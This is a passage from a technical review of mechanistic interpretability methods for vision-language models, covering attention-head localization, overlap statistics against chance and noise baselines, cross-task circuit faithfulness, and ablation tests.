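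The raw share also depends on the number of image tokens. LLaVA-1.6 can use about 1,500 image tokens with only about 70 text tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give more than 95% of it to the image. Measuring concentration avoids this problem but can select different heads. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that, across several models, heads that attend more to the image also tend to spread that attention more widely.

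Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, combined the two measures to find what they call localization heads. They first kept the heads whose share of attention on the image exceeded a threshold, 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each remaining head, they marked the image patches that received above-average attention, grouped adjacent patches into clumps, and calculated the spatial entropy

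$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \log P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of clumps and $P_i$ is clump $i$'s share of the marked patches. One clump gives an entropy of 0, and two equal clumps give about 0.69. Kang and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 pairs of images and descriptions and ranked the heads by how often they were among the ten with the lowest entropy.

A head that always attends to one corner of the image would also have an entropy of 0, so low entropy doesn't show that a head attends to the right object. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the attention maps with the true outlines of the described objects, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Higher-ranked heads tended to have higher IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

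The attention maps are accurate enough to locate objects directly. On one standard test of locating a described object, boxes drawn from three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B were correct for 87.2% of descriptions. Selecting heads by attention share alone gave 23.9%, and by entropy alone 31.3%. But Kang and colleagues read these heads' attention without altering it, so their results don't show that the model relies on these heads.

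### Moving a head's gaze

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did alter it. They looked for heads that follow whatever the model is describing, using comic strips of six panels and Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads in its backbone. They asked what was happening in each panel in turn and scored every head by

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head gives panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always looks at the same panel can score at most 1/6, while one that follows the question can approach 1. The 100 highest-scoring heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model narrates a whole strip, their attention moves from panel to panel along with the text.

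To test whether this attention controls the description, Gandikota and Bau forced these 100 heads to put all their image attention on one chosen panel and asked a general question about the strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, against 16.7% by chance. Redirecting 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and redirecting every head gave 0.9% because the text became junk. The control result depended somewhat on which heads they chose. Heads with below-median gaze scores from anywhere in the model gave 38.6%, still less than half of the main result.

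The method also works outside comics. Directing the gaze heads' attention to an object in a photograph made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The method worked much less well in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it peaked at 39.0%, and it failed in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only when the vision encoder is trained together with the backbone, though they haven't tested this in a controlled comparison.

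### Three sets of visual heads in one model

Gandikota and Bau also selected localization heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, along with "image heads", an earlier set chosen for unusually high attention to the image. They used the same comic strips for these two sets and the gaze heads. Redirecting the top 100 image heads steered 69.0% of answers, and redirecting the top 100 localization heads steered 60.2%. The differences were larger with ten heads from each set, when gaze heads steered 45.3% of answers, localization heads 24.3% and image heads 10.0%.

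| Pair of sets | Shared heads in top 10 | Shared heads in top 100 | Jaccard similarity, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and image heads | 0 | 43 | 0.274 |
| Gaze and localization heads | 1 | 26 | 0.149 |
| Image and localization heads | 0 | 33 | 0.198 |

Random sets of 100 would share about nine heads, so these sets overlap more than chance would predict. Still, their Jaccard similarity is at most 0.274, even though each of the three could be described as the heads one model uses to look at an image. A similarity of 0.2 between a study's perception heads and its reasoning heads therefore wouldn't be enough to show that perception and reasoning are separate, because two sets of perception heads can overlap just as little.

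### From a label to a role

Information can be readable from a head even if the model makes little use of it. For example, when Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write out the coordinates of a described object, it was right 2.92% of the time, but the attention of three of its heads gave the right box 82.3% of the time. Kang and colleagues suggest that these heads may give only indirect support when the model generates text.

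Finding out whether the model uses a head requires changing the head. Jiang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Gandikota and Bau all did this, with controls of varying quality. Masking a whole head is a crude test of a probe because it removes the head's entire output, not just the information the probe reads. A more precise test would erase only the direction the probe uses and check whether the relevant steps fail.

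Jiang and colleagues tried shifting a head's output along a single direction, the difference between its average output on correct and on incorrect answers. Doing this to the visual recall heads of InternVL3-8B raised accuracy on visual recall steps from 88.54% to 91.67%, which is three more correct answers out of 96. Doing it to math heads left MathVista scores unchanged in four of six models. These effects are too small to establish what the heads do.

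Labels that come from the dataset's makers need a different check. Masking one function's heads and testing another function, as Jiang and colleagues did, can show that two labels correspond to different heads, but not that the boundary between the labels is in the right place. If the annotators had labelled all counting steps as visual reception, the same procedure would have found a different set of visual heads, and masking those might also have harmed visual reception most. One could move the counting steps from one label to the other, retrain the probes, and see which heads change labels. Better still, one could group the steps by the heads they depend on, without using the labels, and see whether the perceptual steps group together.

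Attention labels can also miss heads that handle visual information without attending to the image, because an earlier head has already copied that information to a text position. The counting aggregation heads that Che and colleagues describe are an example.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how much labelling heads by where they attend can miss. It separates the heads that read a panel from those that bind items together, relay information or set the language of the answer. Gandikota and Bau's top 100 heads include 23 of the 32 reading heads, but only 3 of the 18 heads involved in binding, 4 of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads. Redirecting attention can't reveal the role of a head that doesn't attend to the image. Masking can, because it removes the head's whole output, but it doesn't show whether that output was visual. Patching between matched images can show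 both the head's role and whether its output was visual, regardless of where the head attends.

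## Measuring overlap and comparing it with chance

Researchers use interventions, probes or attention patterns to score each head for a task, then compare the scores for two tasks. They often report the result as a single overlap figure. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what it measures, how large it would be for two random sets of heads, and how large it would be for two measurements of the same task.

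### Four measures of overlap

Let $A$ and $B$ be the critical heads for two tasks, and $|A|$ the number of heads in $A$. The two most common measures are Jaccard similarity, $J$, and the overlap coefficient, $O$, which is the number of shared heads relative to the smaller set:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad O = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

If the sets are the same size, $J = O/(2 - O)$.

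When two sets differ in size, their Jaccard similarity can be low even if one contains the other. Suppose that colour naming had ten critical heads, all of them among the 43 counting heads that Che and colleagues found. The Jaccard similarity would be 10/43, or 0.23, while the overlap coefficient would be 1. But the overlap coefficient can be high by chance when one set is very large. A set of 392 heads, half of those in the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would contain about half of any other set by chance.

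Both measures treat the most important head on a list the same as the least important one. Two others use the scores themselves. With $s_h$ and $t_h$ for head $h$'s scores on the two tasks, and $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ for the averages over all heads, the correlation $r$ and the weighted Jaccard similarity $W$ are

$$r = \frac{\sum_h (s_h - \bar s)(t_h - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (s_h - \bar s)^2 \sum_h (t_h - \bar t)^2}}, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_h \min(s_h, t_h)}{\sum_h \max(s_h, t_h)}$$

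The published importance scores for counting show how far the four measures can diverge. This example keeps the scores of the top twenty counting heads and sets all others to zero. A hypothetical second task has the same twenty scores but shares only some of the heads. In one version, the tasks share only the top three heads, all in layer 26. In the other, they share only the remaining seventeen.

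| Measure | Only the top three shared | Only the other seventeen shared |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Weighted Jaccard similarity | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The second pair of tasks has a far higher Jaccard similarity than the first, but a far lower correlation. Correlation depends on squared scores, so a few large values can dominate it. The three highest-scoring heads account for 44% of the summed importance but 70% of the summed squares. Correlating ranks instead of scores avoids this, but then the order of more than 700 unimportant heads matters as much as the order of the critical ones. Correlation can also be high because both tasks rely on late layers. Subtracting each layer's average score before computing the correlation removes that effect.

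Weighted Jaccard similarity is a reasonable compromise, but it requires scores that are on the same scale and not negative. If every head scored twice as high on one task as on the other, $W$ would be 0.5 even though the pattern was identical. Dividing each task's scores by their total fixes this. Heads that make the answer less likely have negative scores, so researchers must leave them out or compare them separately.

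### Twenty heads out of 784

The simplest reference value for chance comes from drawing both sets at random from all the heads. Each of the twenty heads in one set has a 20 in 784 chance of also being in the other, so the expected number of shared heads is

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{N} = \frac{20 \times 20}{784} \approx 0.51$$

where $N$ is the number of heads in the pool. This corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.013.

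The hypergeometric test gives the probability of each possible result. The chance that two random sets share exactly $x$ heads is

$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{|A|}{x}\binom{N-|A|}{|B|-x}}{\binom{N}{|B|}}$$

where $\binom{n}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ items from $n$. For two sets of twenty out of 784, the probability is 59% for no shared heads, 32% for one, 8% for two and 1.2% for three or more. Three shared heads would therefore be unusual, although the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.08.

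With lists this short, the test can't show that two tasks share fewer heads than chance would predict, because random sets would most likely share none. The "minimal overlap" between colour naming and other tasks would therefore be consistent with chance even if it were zero. Longer lists give the test more power. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about 13, and the chance of sharing six or fewer is about 2%.

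### When critical heads come from the same layers

If critical heads occur mainly in certain layers, drawing random sets from all 784 heads underestimates the overlap expected by chance. The twenty counting heads are all in layers 16 to 26. Those 11 layers have 308 heads, and two random sets of twenty drawn from them would share an average of 400/308, or about 1.3 heads.

A permutation test can match the layers exactly. Researchers keep the number of critical heads in each layer fixed for both tasks, shuffle which heads in the layer count as critical for one of them, and count the shared heads. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the proportion that produce at least as much overlap as the real data. The expected overlap is

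$$\sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{28}$$

where $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the numbers of critical heads in layer $l$ for the two tasks, and 28 is the number of heads per layer. The published counting list has four heads in layer 20, three each in layers 16, 19, 22 and 26, two in layer 23, and one each in layers 18 and 25. If a second task had the same numbers in each layer, chance would give 58/28, or about 2.1 shared heads. That is four times the figure for the full pool.

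| How the random sets are drawn | Expected shared heads | Chance of at least 4 | Chance of at least 7 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all 784 heads | 0.51 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| From the 308 heads in layers 16 to 26 | 1.30 | 3.2% | 0.007% | under 0.001% |
| Matching the number in each layer | 2.07 | 14% | 0.16% | under 0.001% |

Four shared heads would be strong evidence against chance in the first row but unremarkable in the last. Testing many pairs of tasks further increases the overlap needed. Seven tasks form 21 pairs, so a cautious threshold for each pair is 5% divided by 21, or 0.24%. To pass it, a pair would need four shared heads when heads are drawn from the full pool, six when they are drawn from the 308 heads, and seven with matched layers.

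Even a chance comparison that matches layers may not be strict enough, because heads that share keys and values may tend to matter together. Shuffling the four groups of such heads within each layer, and the heads within each group, would leave the average overlap the same but make large overlaps more common by chance.

The layer-matched test is also narrower, because it measures whether two tasks use the same heads within the layers they use and ignores whether they use the same layers. If all the colour heads were in layer 1, their expected overlap with the counting heads would be zero. An observed overlap of zero would then reflect a difference in which layers the tasks use, which researchers should report separately.

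### A third of the heads, or a similarity of one third

The claim is that counting shares more than 33% of its critical heads with reasoning-heavy tasks. If 33% is a Jaccard similarity, at least ten heads are shared. If it is the fraction of counting's critical heads that are shared, the minimum is seven, which would be a Jaccard similarity of only 7/33, or 0.21.

Che and colleagues don't give the overlap expected by chance, but seven and ten shared heads are both well above it. Seven is 14 times the expected overlap for the full pool, and ten is 20 times. With layers matched as in the table, the ratios fall to 3.4 and 4.8. Random selection is therefore a poor explanation for either number, unless the lists for the other tasks are much more concentrated in a few layers than the counting list.

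The difference matters more for other explanations. The nine counting heads that seem to write numbers could account for all the shared heads if there are seven, but not if there are ten. Reporting the number of shared heads and the sizes of both sets would remove the ambiguity, because readers could then calculate both $J$ and $O$.

The same ambiguity affects results for whole circuits. Feldhus and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B only on text and write that any two of their tasks share about half or more of their components. The lowest Jaccard similarity they give for this is 48.8%. If two circuits with that similarity are about the same size, each shares roughly two thirds of its components with the other.

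### Overlap at different values of k

The choice of twenty heads is arbitrary, and chance overlap rises with the length of the lists:

| Heads per task ($k$) | Expected shared heads | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 0.068 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.15 |
| 392 | 196 | 0.33 |

A Jaccard similarity of one third is far above chance for lists of twenty heads but equals the chance level for lists of 392. Researchers should therefore plot overlap for many list lengths $k$, with the chance level on the same graph.

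The shape of the curve also indicates which heads the tasks share. If overlap is well above chance at $k = 5$ but close to chance by $k = 50$, the tasks share their most important heads and little else. If overlap is not well above chance until $k = 100$, they mainly share minor heads. Gandikota and Bau's gaze heads and image heads follow the second pattern, with none in common among the top ten and 43 among the top 100. The curve is jumpy at very small $k$ because two lists of five heads can have only six possible Jaccard similarities. A conclusion that holds at $k = 20$ but not at 15 or 30 probably depends on a few heads near the cutoff.

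Finding that the components shared at a small $k$ are also shared at a larger $k$ doesn't show that the overlap is stable. A top-100 list always contains the top-50 list from the same scores, so the components common to two such lists must be nested as well. Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for rating a text and another for classifying it, and took the components in both as the model's shared evaluator. For judging grammar in Gemma-3-12B, this set grew from 28 components at 50 edges to 177 at 1,000 edges. They report that every smaller set was fully contained in the larger ones and conclude that the set's identity is stable, but that containment was guaranteed. Tracing the circuits again on new data would test stability.

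### The most that noise allows

Chance gives the lower reference point for overlap, and two samples of the same task give the upper one. For counting, researchers can split the images into two halves, find the critical heads separately in each, and measure how many heads the two lists share. If the lists share only half their heads, it would be unreasonable to expect more overlap between counting and mathematics.

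When one task is noisier than the other, the limit lies between their two same-task values. Let $p_h$ be the probability that head $h$ makes the top twenty for counting in a new sample of images, and $q_h$ the same for colour naming. Two independent samples of counting share $\sum_h p_h^2$ heads on average, two of colour naming share $\sum_h q_h^2$, and one of each share $\sum_h p_h q_h$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

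$$\sum_h p_h q_h \le \sqrt{\sum_h p_h^2 \sum_h q_h^2}$$

so the expected number of heads that the tasks share can't exceed the geometric mean of the two same-task numbers.

Suppose that the top twenty heads from two halves of the counting data have 13 in common, while those from two halves of the colour data have only five in common, because colour naming is so easy that most of its scores are noise. This noise limits the expected overlap between the two tasks to $\sqrt{13 \times 5}$, or about 8.1 heads. If counting and colour naming share seven heads, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.21, but seven is 87% of the limit, so the result gives almost no evidence that the tasks use different heads. If the two halves of the colour data shared 16 heads instead, the limit would be 14.4, and seven would be only about half of it.

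For a fair comparison, every list should come from the same number of images, and the two tasks should use different halves of the data so that their noise is independent. Researchers should also average over many random splits, because the limit applies to averages and a single split can exceed it.

Feldhus and colleagues measured same-task overlap for their text tasks by repeatedly splitting each task's data in half and comparing the top 100 edges. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity for four of their tasks in two models. Random sets of edges scored below 7% in every case.

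| Model | Grammar | Sentence similarity | Preferred replies | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 75.2% | 43.5% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9% | 77.2% | 25.6% | 22.4% |

In Gemma-3-12B, the limit for the overlap between preferred replies and star ratings would be about 24%, so an overlap of 20% would be close to the limit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the limit for grammar and sentence similarity would be about 75%, so an overlap of 20% would be far below it.

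Larger samples raise the limit. With 500 pairs of inputs instead of 145, the same-task figure for star ratings in Gemma-3-12B rose from 22.4% to 46.5%. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this kind of improvement. With $m$ times as much data, a same-task value $R$ should become

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

The formula predicts 50% here, which is close to the observed value even though it is normally used for correlations. In another analysis, Feldhus and colleagues used it to adjust same-task values upwards, because each half has only half the data used for the full circuit.

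Rewording a prompt can lower overlap as much as changing the task does. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the question and renamed labels such as "Sentence" in the similarity prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, the top 50 edges had a Jaccard similarity of 17.7% with the original top 50. They report 24% to 49% for different judgement tasks. Researchers who compare counting with colour naming should therefore include a reworded version of each question, or they might mistake a difference in wording for a difference in skill.

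### Shared heads, separate connections

The result also depends on whether researchers compare heads or the connections between them. Suppose that a counting task uses heads P, Q, R and S through the connections P→Q and R→S, while a colour-naming task uses the same heads through P→S and R→Q. The Jaccard similarity is 1 for heads and 0 for connections, so a study that compares only heads would not detect that the model routes information differently in the two tasks.

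For each pair of circuits, Feldhus and colleagues calculated one Jaccard similarity for the components (the node value) and another for the connections (the edge value). The components are attention heads and whole MLPs, and both measures ignore token positions. For every pair of tasks in Gemma-3-12B, the node value was well above the edge value at the same number of edges. They report node values at 200 edges of 61.0% for grammar and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), 62.3% for entailment and sentence similarity, and 48.8% for grammar and preferred replies. The edge values for six pairs of tasks ranged from 16% to 42%. They conclude that the tasks use the same components but partly different connections between them.

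Some of this gap is inevitable because a model has far fewer components than edges, so random sets of components overlap more. In a separate comparison of methods, Feldhus and colleagues report the ratio of their results to a level of overlap that only 1% of random sets reach. These ratios imply that the level is about 0.10 for components and 0.0025 for edges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap is 0.55 for components, about six times the random level, and 0.31 for edges, about 125 times the random level. A component curve above an edge curve therefore doesn't by itself show that two tasks use shared parts in different ways. Researchers have to compare each curve with its own chance level and same-task limit.

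Edge overlap also depends heavily on the method. When Feldhus and colleagues changed only the rules for calculating gradients, the edge values for the six pairs in Gemma-3-12B rose to between 52% and 57%. Two of the three node values above barely changed, while the third, for grammar and preferred replies, rose to 65.6%. The original gap between nodes and edges therefore came partly from how the method ranked the edges. Studies of heads in vision-language models avoid this source of variation but can't detect differences in routing.

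Measuring overlap layer by layer can reveal effects of the answer format. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuit for rating sentence similarity with circuits for rating other things, and with a circuit for classifying the same sentence pairs as similar or not. In the final layers, the similarity-rating circuit overlapped more with every other rating circuit than with the classification circuit, even though only the classification task was also about similarity. This gives some support to the concern that a shared number format inflates the overlap between counting and mathematics.

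### Active neurons and critical heads

Overlap figures are often much higher when researchers select the most active parts of a model instead of the parts that change the answer. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models and text-only models share more than half of their most active neurons during multi-step inference. The paper defines a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values.

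To find these neurons, Cui and colleagues had text models solve written mathematics problems and vision-language models solve geometry problems with figures. They selected a neuron if zeroing it changed the model's output vector by more than a threshold on every input. In practice, they saved computation by measuring the change at the output of the neuron's own layer. The method involves a kind of ablation, but it measures how much a neuron contributes to a vector rather than how it affects the answer.

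Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 neurons, with 667 found only in one and 942 only in the other, for a Jaccard similarity of 74.5% and an overlap coefficient of 87.6%. Three other pairs had Jaccard similarities between 68.3% and 71.5%. The last pair, LLaVA-Next-8B and a version of Llama 3, had 48.0%, so "more than half" doesn't hold for every pair by Jaccard similarity.

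Cui and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, which could be substantial. Most of the shared neurons are in the matrices that produce keys, which contain only 14,336 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers with four sets of 128). If all the selected neurons in both models came from these matrices, choosing them at random would give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.24. The observed 0.745 is much higher, but the two models are built on the same language backbone, so they may have inherited many of the shared neurons without developing similar ways of reasoning.

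The selection rule favours neurons that are always active, since a neuron has to pass the threshold on every input. Such neurons can inflate the overlap between any two tasks. Suppose that 40 heads are always among a model's 50 most active. The top-50 lists for counting and for colour naming would share at least those 40, giving a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.67, even if the heads that distinguish three objects from five played no part in colour naming. Patching between matched images avoids this problem because a head whose output is the same for both images gets a score of zero.

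Cui and colleagues tested the shared neurons by zeroing them in three vision-language models. Scores on MathVista fell to zero, while zeroing equally many random neurons from the same layers and matrices lowered them much less. They conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for inference and specific to it. But scores also fell to zero on MME and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get some right. A score of zero suggests that the damaged models no longer gave usable answers. The shared neurons are evidently essential to these models, but the results don't connect them to reasoning any more than to perception.

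## Testing one task's heads on another task

An overlap figure shows how many heads two tasks share, but not what those heads can do. Suppose counting and mathematics share ten of their twenty critical heads. Those ten might be enough to do most of either task, or they might be useless without the rest. To find out, researchers keep, exchange or remove one task's components and run the model on the other task. They can also train the model on one task and measure how its performance on the other changes.

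### Running a task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task performs a different one. To test a colour-naming circuit on counting, researchers run the model on a counting image and corrupt everything outside the colour circuit, using activations from the matched image with a different count. For task $A$ and the circuit of task $B$, the score is

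$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{A,B} - b'_A}{b_A - b'_A}$$

where $m_{A,B}$ is performance on task $A$ with only $B$'s circuit intact, and $b_A$ and $b'_A$ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted inputs.

Even $A$'s own circuit rarely recovers all of the performance on $A$, so Hanna and colleagues divide $F(A,B)$ by that circuit's score, $F(A,A)$. Kisako and colleagues do the same in their work on arithmetic and language.

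Small denominators can inflate both versions. Suppose the colour circuit recovers 0.15 of the performance on counting. The normalized score is 0.17 if counting's own circuit recovers 0.90, but 0.75 if it recovers only 0.20. If the full model's logit difference changes by only 0.5 between the clean and corrupted images, a stray effect of 0.3 produces a faithfulness of 0.6. Researchers should also report the unnormalized scores and the score of a random circuit of the same size.

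Hanna and colleagues used this test on GPT-2 small to find out whether overlap could be used in place of faithfulness. They started with the circuits for their six text tasks. Because these tasks might have had nothing in common, they added three that were closely related to existing ones, such as naming a country's capital, which reverses the existing task of naming the country for a given capital.

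Across all pairs, the correlation with cross-task faithfulness was 0.86 for overlap in components and 0.83 for overlap in connections. Overlap may still be a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly, because easy cases probably account for much of the correlation. Most pairs had little overlap in connections and almost no transfer, while close variants had plenty of both.

At moderate overlap, the similarity between two circuits no longer reliably predicted how well each worked on the other's task. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 for components. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.20 on the category task. Circuits for two variants of a task about choosing a larger number had a similar overlap, 0.64, and transferred well in both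 directions. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

The category circuit was much larger than the others, which could explain some of the asymmetry. A circuit containing the whole model would pass every test. Which components two circuits share also matters. For instance, a circuit without the crucial connection from the input to the first MLP can fail no matter how many other connections it shares with the target circuit.

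*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes a bias in cross-task faithfulness. A circuit scores higher if it includes components that help with the target task, but also if it leaves out components that work against it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses.

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) found another mismatch between overlap and transfer. The researchers trained a text model with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, for example by copying, repeating or reversing them, and found a circuit of individual activations for each of ten operations. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard similarity between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, at 0.36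 to 0.42, but transferred less well than others. The swapping circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly, while the repeating circuit copied 90% correctly.

Some of this overlap may be due to chance. The largest circuit keeps 39% of the model's activations, and two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.24.

Scores also depend on which parts of the output researchers examine. The correct answers for copying and swapping differ only at the two ends of the string. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on the swapping task over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the two ends. A visual task with full-sentence answers would have the same problem, since a circuit could get most of its score from words like "there are".

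Mondorf and colleagues take the score of 0.01 as a sign that the copying circuit keeps copying even on inputs that require a swap. Their ablation might contribute to this, because it set activations outside the circuit to their averages on the copying task, which left the rest of the model in a state typical of copying. Using averages from the swapping task instead would show how much of the behaviour comes from the circuit itself.

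Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could do a task that requires writing the last symbol twice, but the two combined got 78% right. A circuit that fails on a task may therefore still contain components useful for it.

Transfer can fail even between versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same text task that differ in features such as syntax or complexity. The average Jaccard similarity of the circuits' top connections ranges from 0.30 to 0.66, and some pairs fail to transfer in either direction. Reworded questions are therefore as useful a control for transfer as for overlap.

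### Exchanging parts of two circuits

A circuit can fail on another task because of one unsuitable part, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped circuits one section at a time between image and text versions of the same tasks. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its position in a row, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

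They divided every prompt into the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. They tied each component to a position, so the same head could count as different components in two circuits. For the data section they ignored positions, because image patches and words don't line up. They calculated overlap separately for heads and neurons, then averaged the two so that the neurons, which are far more numerous, wouldn't dominate the result.

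They corrected the Jaccard similarity $J$ for chance with

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

where $J_{\text{random}}$ is the similarity of two random circuits of the same sizes. This correction produced the figures of 12% for the question section and 38% for the answer section, and one close to zero for the data section.

To exchange the question section, they replaced that part of the text circuit with its counterpart from the image circuit and ran the text task, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. The score compares the exchange with a random replacement:

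$$S = \frac{F_{\text{exchanged}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means the borrowed section works as well as the original, and 0 means it works no better than the same number of random components. The question and answer sections scored well, but the data section scored about 0. Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that different components do similar work at the question and answer positions.

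Nikankin and colleagues didn't swap circuit sections between counting and colour naming. Such a swap would be easier to interpret, because both questions could follow the same image, with identical activations at the image positions. If counting got worse with the colour circuit's image section, counting must need something at those positions that colour naming does not. If only the question section failed to transfer, the tasks would appear to diverge when the model gathers information for its answer.

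### Giving image tokens a second pass

The exchange results suggested that the data section caused the models' lower accuracy on images. Qwen2-VL-7B solved 99.2% of arithmetic problems written as text and 67.6% of those shown as images. Pixtral-12B, however, counted more accurately from images (66.1%) than from text (49.3%).

Nikankin and colleagues found that the vectors at image positions become more similar to those for the equivalent text as they pass through the layers. However, they become most similar only after later positions have already collected information from them. To make these vectors available sooner, the researchers used a method called back-patching, in which they recorded the vectors in a later layer, ran the model again, and inserted them into an earlier layer. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32% of the gap with text.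 On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each model and task. The average also depends heavily on Pixtral-12B's gain of 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene. The average for the other 14 combinations of model and task is about 3.7 points. Choosing the layers on half of the prompts and testing on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

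Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which might help whether or not they resemble text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions and found smaller gains than with images in roughly 79% of cases. But the models often had little room to improve on text. For example, all three already judged the mood of written scenes correctly at least 97% of the time.

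If the effect is real, some visual errors occur because information becomes usable too late. Lists of the critical heads for perception and for reasoning would not reveal these errors, because every head on both lists could be intact.

### Removing one task's heads and testing both

Keeping only a circuit tests whether its components are enough for a task. Removing them tests whether the model needs them. In cross-ablation, researchers remove the critical heads for one task and measure performance on both. The following accuracies are invented:

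| Heads removed | Counting | Colour naming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 20 random heads from matching layers | 85% | 96% |
| 20 counting heads | 30% | 94% |
| 20 colour heads | 84% | 40% |

If researchers remove only the counting heads and this ruins counting but spares colour naming, they have found a single dissociation. That could happen even if both tasks used the same heads, because colour naming might be easier and the model might still get it right after losing much of the relevant information.

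The last row makes this a double dissociation, since removing the colour heads has the opposite effect. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain that, because if colour naming were just more robust, damage that ruined it should ruin counting too. A double dissociation is therefore much better evidence that the tasks depend on different components, although they may still share others.

Removing random heads shows how much harm any removal would do, but the random heads should come from the same layers as the critical ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this in a tiny text model, Pythia-14M, comparing the removal of layer 3 heads that seem to help resolve ambiguous words with the removal of other heads in that layer. The cross-function tests by Jiang and colleagues lacked a same-layer control.

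The amount of damage should also be comparable, because twenty heads might be nearly everything that colour naming depends on but only a fraction of what counting uses. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) handles this by removing a text task's most important features until faithfulness on that task drops to 0.3, then measuring the harm to other tasks. The removals mostly harmed the target task, except in closely related pairs such as two translation tasks. These features are learned directions in the model's activations, but the same rule would work for heads.

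Removing some heads harms performance on many tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads found on one text dataset reduced Llama models' accuracy to near zero on three of six other datasets. Removing heads like these would harm both counting and colour naming, so testing on an unrelated third task would help to identify them.

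Researchers can also remove the heads that two tasks share separately from those unique to each task. If counting and mathematics depend on shared reasoning components, removing their shared heads should harm both much more than colour naming. A study limited to heads may still overstate how separate the tasks are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) divides pairs of text circuits into shared and task-specific parts, and finds that MLPs make up most of the shared part while heads are mainly in the task-specific parts.

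### When memory and image disagree

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used ablation to separate answers based on an image from answers based on memory. They showed images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to five vision-language models and asked either what colour the object was in the image or what colour it usually is. For each model, they kept only the images for which it answered both questions as expected, which left 73 to 212 of the 467 images.

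To find the relevant heads, they kept the image fixed and patched each head's output at the last token between the runs for the two questions. They selected the 8 to 24 heads per model that strongly moved the answer towards the other run's answer, then set these heads' outputs to zero. They also selected a second set of heads by keeping the question fixed and changing the object's colour in the image. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the competing colour when they zeroed each set.

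| Model | Memory answers, heads chosen by question | Image answers, heads chosen by question | Memory answers, heads chosen by image | Image answers, heads chosen by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
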